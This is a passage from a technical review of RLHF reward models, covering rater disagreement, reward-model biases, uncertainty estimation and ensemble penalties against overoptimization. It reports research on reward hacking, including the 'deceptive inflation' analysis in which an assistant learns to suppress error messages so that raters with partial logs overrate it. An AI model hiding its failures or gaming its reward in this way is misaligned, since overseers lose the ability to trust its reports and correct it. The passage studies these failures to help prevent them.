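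The researchers then collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched raters' preferences on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
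|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models initially had higher jailbreak rates than the standard one, so learning a distribution didn't help by itself. The improvement came from ranking responses by the first percentile of their scores, which is close to the worst case across contexts. This gives a low score to a harmful response that has high ratings in one group of labels and very low ratings in the other. The jailbreak rates are for the reward models, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot against those models.

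Scoring by the worst case suits a dataset in which harmlessness should act as a veto. It would still favor leaving out the Pell Grant, because mentioning the grant is worth −1 in the worst case, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone.

### Why raters split

Knowing exactly how raters split doesn't explain the split. Suppose 70% of labels favor A. All raters might lean toward A and choose it 70% of the time, or 70% might always want A and 30% always want B. It's also possible that 40% prefer A and the rest have no preference, but toss a coin because the form makes them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations, however many labels there are. Two changes to data collection can: asking the same rater twice and letting raters abstain. In their model, the three cases would look like this:

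| Explanation | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different labels | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward A | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always want A, 30% always want B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% want A, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The right response to split labels depends on why they are split. If the cause is noise, the labels should be averaged. If raters have a lasting disagreement, different users might need different answers. If raters had no preference but were forced to choose, it may help to ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three cases with identical shares of labels. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance at telling them apart, and only a rule that used both repeated labels and abstentions identified all three reliably. The model assumes that a rater's second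 label is a fresh judgment. If raters remember and repeat their first answer, noise would look like firm disagreement.

When raters have lasting differences in preference, a developer might want to know which types of rater exist and how common each is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows with a short counterexample that one pairwise label per rater isn't enough to tell in general. If half the raters have exactly the opposite reward function to the other half, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if no one had any preference.

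Asking raters to choose among three responses can show whether they disagree or have no preference. Suppose the responses are curt, neutral and chatty, and half of the raters value them at −2, 0 and 2, while the other half value them at 2, 0 and −2. Raters split evenly on every pair, but when all three responses appear together, only 12% pick the neutral one, compared with 33% if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics showing that such choices determine the whole distribution of rater types if rewards are linear in known features and the responses vary enough. Many varied pairwise labels from each rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

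One experiment simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Three-way choices raised accuracy on the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, but lowered it slightly on the third type, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap to those models remained.

The impossibility result applies to strict identifiability, which requires a unique solution for every possible set of parameters. Exactly opposite types rule this out. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that a random draw would almost never hit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items is generically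 identifiable from pairwise choices.

Counting equations makes this plausible. Five items give ten pairwise probabilities, enough to determine nine unknowns (four relative scores for each type of rater, plus the share of raters who belong to one of the types). Four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns. The theorem assumes that there are two types and that these probabilities are known exactly, but an RLHF dataset often has one label per pair, and nobody knows the number of types in advance.

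### Raters who see only part of what happened

Checking becomes harder when a model acts through software tools and the rater sees only a summary or a log. In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant can install software and suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a failure that appears in the log −5, and a hidden failure −6. If the log shows no sign of an installation, the assistant may have never tried or may have hidden a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values that log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a log that shows the error.

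If half of all installations succeed, suppressing errors appears to be worth 1.5 on average and reporting them 0.5, but the true values are 0 and 0.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, and more ratings from the same rater only reinforce this behavior. RLHF stops favoring it once the rater believes that more than five in six silent logs come from failed installations.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better than the truly best policy and leads the rater to overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if successful installations leave no trace in the log, an assistant may print pages of detail that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. The researchers assume that each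 outcome always produces the same log and that comparisons are unlimited. They prove that if the truly best policy doesn't also look best to the rater, an RLHF policy that falls short of it must show at least one of these failures.

They then ask what a learner could infer if it knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Modeling the beliefs helps, but some ambiguity can remain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value of the two outcomes under the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks the outcomes equally likely, values of 6 and 6 fit the ratings as well as 106 for a success with suppressed errors and −94 for one without, and the second pair would reward hiding errors. The ratings can't distinguish these pairs, so their relative probability depends entirely on the prior. The same is true of the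 constant that preference labels can't determine, but here the ambiguity also affects which policy is chosen.

In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous. This version was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes in modeling those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

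### Biases in trained reward models

Direct tests find systematic biases in published reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which are words or word fragments. The models overvalued common tokens. They also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the question was negative, much as framing affects people.

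The models also gave low scores to words for some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. If raters reject hateful responses and those responses often name a group, a reward model can learn to penalize the group's name. One-word answers are very unlike ordinary chatbot responses, so the test doesn't show how large these effects are in normal use. Similarly trained models also differed considerably from one another, but disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a bias that all its members share.

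The usual way to correct a known bias is to adjust the reward directly, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can replace one bias with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, using either no length penalty or one of two penalty strengths, and repeated each setting four times.

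| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models give confident answers higher scores, so a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length does so through confidence. But hedging takes words, so a length penalty would discourage it even if the reward model scored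 confident and hedged answers equally. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Other biases may be linked in the same way. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the researchers found no significant change in their measure of flattery in the training experiment.

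Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, but the policy trained on the corrected reward produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on the fixed set can't distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature or makes the policy worse, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. In their proof, changing only the reference model can produce each of these outcomes with the same test set and reward models. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to optimize one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then measure true quality and the other suspected biases in both policies' responses. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none for which all of these results were reported. For 12 of the methods, the published results showed that the policy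 had improved, but not whether another bias had grown.

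## How well can a reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

A standard reward model gives each response a single number, which doesn't show whether the estimate is based on four labels or 100. To express epistemic uncertainty, a reward model needs a second output, a spread u that is wider where the labels leave more doubt about the reward. Most methods train or simulate several reward models, then use the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as u.

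### Whole copies, small heads and adapters

The method that takes the most compute trains several copies of the entire network. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) starts every ensemble member from the same pre-trained language model, gives it a new output layer with random weights and fine-tunes all of its layers on preference labels. It also resamples the data for each member, so that every label has an even chance of counting twice or not at all. This imitates the chance variation in collecting a dataset. Dropping half the labels hardly changes a response's score when many labels bear on it, but the members' scores can differ widely when only a few do. If three members score a response at 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is 0.9 and u is 0.5.

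Training many copies of a large network takes a lot of compute, so later methods often share one network among the ensemble's members. *RewardUQ* builds two such ensembles. In the first, a frozen language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and 20 small networks, or heads, each turn the embedding into a score. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty can hold each one near its starting point so that they don't all converge on the same function. The starting weights then act somewhat like draws from a prior. The second ensemble uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers of a frozen network. Its eight members can compute different embeddings, but the small matrices limit how much the embeddings can differ. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward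 Overoptimisation*, chose a design between the two, in which three linear heads share a network that trains along with them.

Monte Carlo dropout simulates an ensemble with a single network by setting a random selection of its internal values to zero. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, which implies a reward for each response through the ratio of the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. It makes 20 random selections for each response and uses the mean and standard deviation of the implied rewards as the reward and its uncertainty u. The weakness of this method is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which is a setting. For a linear output layer with weights w, inputs z and dropout rate p, the variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squares of w_i z_i. This formula doesn't include the number of labels, so the spread needn't shrink as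 labels accumulate.

### A posterior for the last layer

The Bayesian linear head computes its spread from a formula. The score is θᵀz, a weighted sum of the entries in the embedding, and each weight in θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Combining this prior with the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a posterior with no simple form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centered on its peak, whose width depends on how sharply the posterior curves there. The matrix H measures that curvature:

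H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

The sum runs over all labels, z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two compared responses, p is the predicted probability that the first one wins, and I is the identity matrix. The spread of a response's score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H measures how much evidence the labels provide about each direction in the embedding. A label adds evidence only in the direction in which the two responses differ, and it adds the most when the model predicts that each response is about equally likely to be preferred.

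This spread can distinguish datasets that produce the same score. In the earlier example with a Gaussian prior on the reward gap, the estimate of 0.51 from four labels has a spread of 0.72, and the estimate of 1.04 from 100 labels has a spread of 0.22. An estimate of 0.51 from 5,000 labels would have a spread of only 0.03.

The formula also shows which comparisons remain uncertain after labeling. Suppose the embedding has two entries, accuracy and confidence, and all 100 labels compare a correct, confident answer with a wrong, hesitant one, so every difference is (1, 1). For simplicity, λ is 1 and each label counts as 1 instead of p(1 − p). The spread of the gap between two such answers then falls from 1.41 to 0.10. For a correct, hesitant answer against a wrong, confident one, the difference is (1, −1) and the spread stays at its prior value of 1.41.

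*RewardUQ* also counts each label as 1 instead of p(1 − p), because p changes whenever the weights do and recomputing the sum takes a lot of compute. Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, each label counts at least four times as much as it should, and the spread in well-covered directions is at most half as wide as it should be. As a result of the change, H depends only on which responses the raters compared, not on which ones they chose.

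*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* places a posterior over only the reward model's head, which has about 512 parameters and sits on a frozen language model. The other estimators also vary some parts of the reward model and hold the rest fixed.

| Estimator | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | All weights, and which labels count | The pre-trained starting weights |
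| Head ensemble | The weights of the heads | The embedding |
| LoRA ensemble | Small additions to the network's layers | The network beneath them |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which internal values become zero | All trained weights |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of the last layer | The embedding |

All five also assume the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so none of them expresses doubt about how raters choose.

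### Why scores need centering

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary level, which can distort the spread of scores across an ensemble. If one member scores two responses at 5 and 4 and another scores them at 2 and 1, they agree on the reward gap, yet their scores for the first response have a standard deviation of 2.1. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt removes this apparent disagreement, leaving both members with scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

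*RewardUQ* centers scores during training by penalizing the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead subtract each member's average score on a separate set of responses, then divide by a scale factor because members' scores can also differ in scale. They point out that subtracting one average across all prompts doesn't remove differences on particular prompts, where one member may give higher scores than another. Gleave and Irving avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the probability that one response beats another, because the constants in members' scores cancel when that probability is calculated.

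The Bayesian head has the same difficulty in another form. Any component shared by all embeddings cancels in z₁ − z₂, so H contains only λ in that direction. If one embedding entry equals 1 for every response and λ is 0.01, that entry alone makes u at least 10, however many labels there are. Replacing z in the formula with the difference between two embeddings removes the shared component and gives the spread of the reward gap.

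### The starting model as a hidden assumption

Holding the pre-trained representation fixed matters because different language models can lead to different reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in one word. On prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

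The pre-trained language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and persisted. The preference labels therefore hadn't determined the ranking, and a posterior that included uncertainty about the representation would remain spread over both rankings. The members of an ensemble of Gemma copies all start with Gemma's ranking, so they may agree closely about something that came from Gemma rather than from raters.

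Afrin and Shihab work out what such shared errors do to an ensemble. Suppose that each of five reward models has errors with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between members' errors then affects the error of their average and their visible disagreement in opposite ways:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
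| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, their average becomes less accurate while their scores appear more certain. Adding members wouldn't help much, since at a correlation of 0.6 even an unlimited number would leave an error of 0.77. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member overrates a response by 2, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 2, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

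### An early test on summaries

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a variance estimate is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 with full ensembles of a 417-million-parameter language model, using the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, raters chose that summary about 70% of the time.

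They then used the spread to decide which comparisons to label. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and got a label for the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, this reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules also did no better than random choice.

The selection rule, rather than the spread, might have been at fault, so they tested the spread directly. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They could then calculate the ensemble's actual error on every pair and compare it with the members' disagreement. The rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two randomly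 chosen pairs, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A well-calibrated reward model can still have a poor spread. If it predicts 60% for two pairs whose true probabilities are 80% and 40%, it is right on average but off by 20 points on each. Calibration concerns total uncertainty, much of which in preference data comes from the raters' own randomness. It doesn't test whether u is larger for the pairs the model has got wrong.

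Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to linear heads on a shared network and suggest that separate reward models may be necessary. But Gleave and Irving had fine-tuned every layer of every member, so separate copies of one pre-trained model were not enough. Their own explanation remains untested because they didn't build an ensemble from several pre-trained models. They also studied only one task, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

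### Four estimators side by side

*RewardUQ* compares the two shared-network ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, and the Bayesian linear head on newer models. It starts from either Qwen3 general language models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It trains each estimator on one of three datasets (UltraFeedback and two others), which range from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tests it on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

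The main measure uses the interval from r − βu to r + βu, where r is the reward score, u is its estimated uncertainty, and β is a multiplier unrelated to the KL coefficient. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score is roughly the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, adjusted for overall accuracy. An estimator therefore scores well if it is confident mainly when its predictions are correct.

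The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model made the largest difference. Both methods that rely on a frozen embedding did much better with Skywork than with plain Qwen3. With plain Qwen3, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better than those two methods because they can adapt the network itself.

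The Skywork models' advantage also weakens the Bayesian reading of u. Their 26 million earlier pairs shaped the embedding but don't enter H, so u measures only the uncertainty that remains after the later labels. If the earlier pairs contained a systematic error, u would not account for it.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. As models grew, confident errors became less common, but this decline was slower than the rise in confident correct predictions. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but they were slightly overconfident too on the pairs they were sure about.

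Calibration looked better. The expected calibration error (ECE) generally stayed below 0.1 on RewardBench. ECE groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. A second measure checks whether observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.04 on this measure, although the error rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

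A model can get low values on these two measures without making informative predictions. The test includes every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50% would have an ECE of zero, and bounds from 0% to 100% could never fail. The ranking score guards against such uninformative predictions, but it depends on the multiplier β, which was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. One unit of u therefore represents different amounts of uncertainty in different methods, whereas it would represent the same amount if u were a true posterior standard deviation in each.

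*RewardUQ* evaluated these estimates without training any policy against them, to isolate them from the many other settings that affect reinforcement learning. The results therefore concern fixed responses, none of which came from a policy trained against these reward models.

### When the policy moves away from the labels

A fixed test weights each kind of response by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose that 1% of test predictions concern flattering answers to which the reward model assigns a 95% chance of winning, though they win only 30% of the time. This mistake adds at most 0.0065 to the ECE. Reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common because they score well. Once they account for half of the predictions, the same mistake contributes 0.325, although the reward model hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues make the general point that accuracy on the responses that raters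 labeled doesn't guarantee accuracy on those that the optimized policy produces.

Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses may not make a reward model accurate on a later policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that no setting of the network's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the weights that best fit the starting policy's responses, and different weights would fit a later policy's responses better, even with unlimited labels. This also makes disagreement within an ensemble a less reliable warning of error, because models that all reach the same imperfect fit will agree even where they are wrong.

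Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that has many peaks over a two-dimensional space and a reward model with only four hidden units. The model was accurate near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. They corrected the model by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy was likely to produce. After three rounds of retraining, the policy came close to the best possible.

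On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, a three-round version raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. This is weaker evidence for reweighting than it appears. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which shrinks even a millionfold difference between weights to about 1.4%. A separate run achieved about two-thirds of the gain by moving the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, without changing the reward model.

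In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured a reward model's calibration as its inputs changed. They took a model trained on English text and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
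| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Changing the responses did more damage than changing the prompts, which matters because reinforcement learning changes the responses. In a second test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random words. A few edits reduced accuracy faster than confidence, making the model overconfident, but after many edits confidence collapsed too and calibration recovered. A policy that gradually moves away from the reward model's training data would reach the overconfident region first. However, random edits don't imitate a search for high scores, and the original labels may no longer be correct for heavily garbled summaries.

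Reward-model ensembles don't reliably disagree more about responses that are further from their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), DPO policies trained with a higher β, which holds them closer to the reference model, produced responses nearer to the center of the reward model's training data, but the ensemble's disagreement rose with every increase in β. The paper suggests that low diversity among the responses contributed. Distance from a single central point is a crude measure, but the result is evidence against treating high disagreement as a sign that the policy has moved away from the training data.

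A reward model can stay calibrated when the policy changes somewhat. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model on math problems against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They had calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 answers from four other models. Over 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, and the average reward stayed slightly below true accuracy.

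In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and the ECE rose to 0.11. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy hadn't learned to deceive it. The calibration came from problems of mixed difficulty and didn't carry over to hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled hard answers. In math, an answer key supplies those labels and exposes the error. With human preferences, a developer would need to collect new labels on the current policy's responses to detect the failure.

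## Does penalizing uncertain rewards prevent overoptimization?

An uncertainty estimate changes training only if the pipeline uses it when scoring the policy's responses. The usual method lowers a response's reward when the members of an ensemble disagree about it. In experiments since 2023, this penalty has delayed overoptimization and sometimes prevented it, mainly where the members make different mistakes. It doesn't protect against mistakes that all the members share.

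### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models into one reward:

R_mean = (1/k) Σ r_i

R_min = the lowest r_i

R_var = R_mean − λ × (1/k) Σ (r_i − R_mean)²

The minimum is also known as worst-case optimization and the variance penalty as uncertainty-weighted optimization. The coefficient λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose that five reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5:

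| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

One reward model overrates B so badly that the mean puts B above A, and a policy trained on the mean could exploit that error. The other two rules put B below A. Four of the five models give response C their highest score, but the minimum ranks it below A because of the fifth, so a cautious rule can penalize a response that most models favor. Still, the minimum needs no tuning, and it overestimates a response only if every model does.

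The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because variance is in squared units. If every score in the table were four times as large, C would earn 10 − 8 = 2 and A would earn 4, which reverses their order. A value of λ that suits one ensemble may therefore be too strong for another. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula, as limits or approximations.

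### A test against a gold model

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They used these labels to train ensembles of five smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The members of an ensemble differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

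They ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models by up to about 30% without flipped labels and about 75% with them. These percentages depend on where the gold scale's zero is set, because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The shape of the curves is firmer evidence. With flipped labels, the gold score peaked and then declined under the mean, but it didn't decline in the tested range under the minimum or the variance penalty.

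Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test with reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the reward models or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The KL penalty penalizes every departure from the reference model, including good ones. The uncertainty penalty mainly penalizes responses on which the reward models disagree, so a weaker KL penalty is enough when the two are combined.

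Larger reward models and more labels also improved the gold score, and the ensembles added to those gains. The minimum and the variance penalty both did better than a single model, even when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

### Human labels and 25 reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles faithfully. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preference labels, while those for the third learned from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another.

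The researchers pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size had the same architecture and training corpus but different random seeds. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. The researchers could then build two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with members from different pre-training runs and one with members that shared a pre-training run and differed only in fine-tuning.

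The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out labels, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged under optimization. On summaries and assistant responses, two reward models with different pre-training ranked a different best-of-16 response first more than half of the time. The response that one reward model scored highest got lower scores from the others, and the drop was larger for models with different pre-training. This result supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pre-trained model makes ensemble members too similar.

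More varied ensembles also chose better responses. In best-of-n sampling on the summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the chosen summaries with those of the fine-tuned starting model, using the largest reward models and the mean rule:

| Reward model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Ensemble with different pre-training | 90% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
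| Single model, on average | 85.3% |

A larger T5 model judged these comparisons. It was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. The researchers therefore added a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those labels. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles. Under reinforcement learning, though, its ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's, which suggests that the T5 judge missed some of it.

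Penalizing disagreement among the reward models helped little. Averaging their rewards was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean was slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summarization. Most of the ensembles' advantage in this study therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, which does not require estimating uncertainty.

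The ensembles also failed when their members agreed. About 8% of the human-labeled assistant responses were lists, both among those raters chose and among those they rejected. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists, both with the full ensemble of differently pre-trained models and with three of its five members used alone. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied much longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

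### Why the two studies disagree

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | A gold model, with 0% or 25% of labels flipped | Human raters |
| Differences between members | Output layer's starting weights, data order | Fine-tuning seed, with or without a different pre-training seed |
| Judge | The same gold model | A larger model trained on the same labels, and PaLM 2 |
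| How reward is compared with KL divergence in reinforcement learning | Both tracked during training, for 3,000 steps in most runs | Both measured after training roughly to convergence, separately for each KL weight |

The kind of error in the labels probably matters most. Random flips have no common cause, so a reward model can fit them only by memorizing individual examples. Ensemble members may memorize different examples, in which case their disagreement reveals the errors. Human errors often follow a visible feature such as length or layout. Every member can learn that feature from the same labels, and then they all make the same error and disagreement doesn't reveal it.

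The choice of judge can also hide some errors. Coste and colleagues use a gold model to define quality, so if it scores lists too highly, a policy that writes more lists counts as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such changes directly by measuring the format and length of responses. They also point out that a policy tracked during a single run may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Further training could then reveal overoptimization that the run had not reached.

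### Agreement far from the labels

Reward models can share the same error. Suppose that raters compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.09, 0.095, 0.10, 0.105 and 0.11 to the score for each extra word. A summary 10 words longer than another then scores 1.0 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the models. One that is 200 words longer scores 20 higher, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

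Disagreement and reward have both grown twentyfold. Each extra word still adds 0.09 to the reward under the minimum rule, and 0.093 after subtracting one standard deviation. The variance penalty grows faster than the reward, but with λ at 0.5 the penalized reward keeps rising until the summary is 2,000 words longer. If people dislike any summary over 60 words, none of these rules stops the policy from exceeding that length.

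The labels in the example provide no evidence about summaries of 200 words. A posterior that reflected this would include reward functions that level off or fall after 40 words, since they fit the labels just as well. The ensemble contains no such functions because all five members extrapolate in the same way. Their agreement reflects what they have in common, such as their architecture and training method, and adds no evidence about what people want.

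Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, toward responses that every model in the ensemble scores highly. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout, which doesn't measure distance from the data either. Some methods instead calculate a set of plausible reward functions without an ensemble and train the policy against the one that gives it the lowest reward. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, such a set accounts for uncertainty due to the limited number of labels but not uncertainty about the pre-trained representation.

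Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model, one that can't represent the truth. On that view, an uncertainty estimate that assumes the model is correct will miss part of the risk.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

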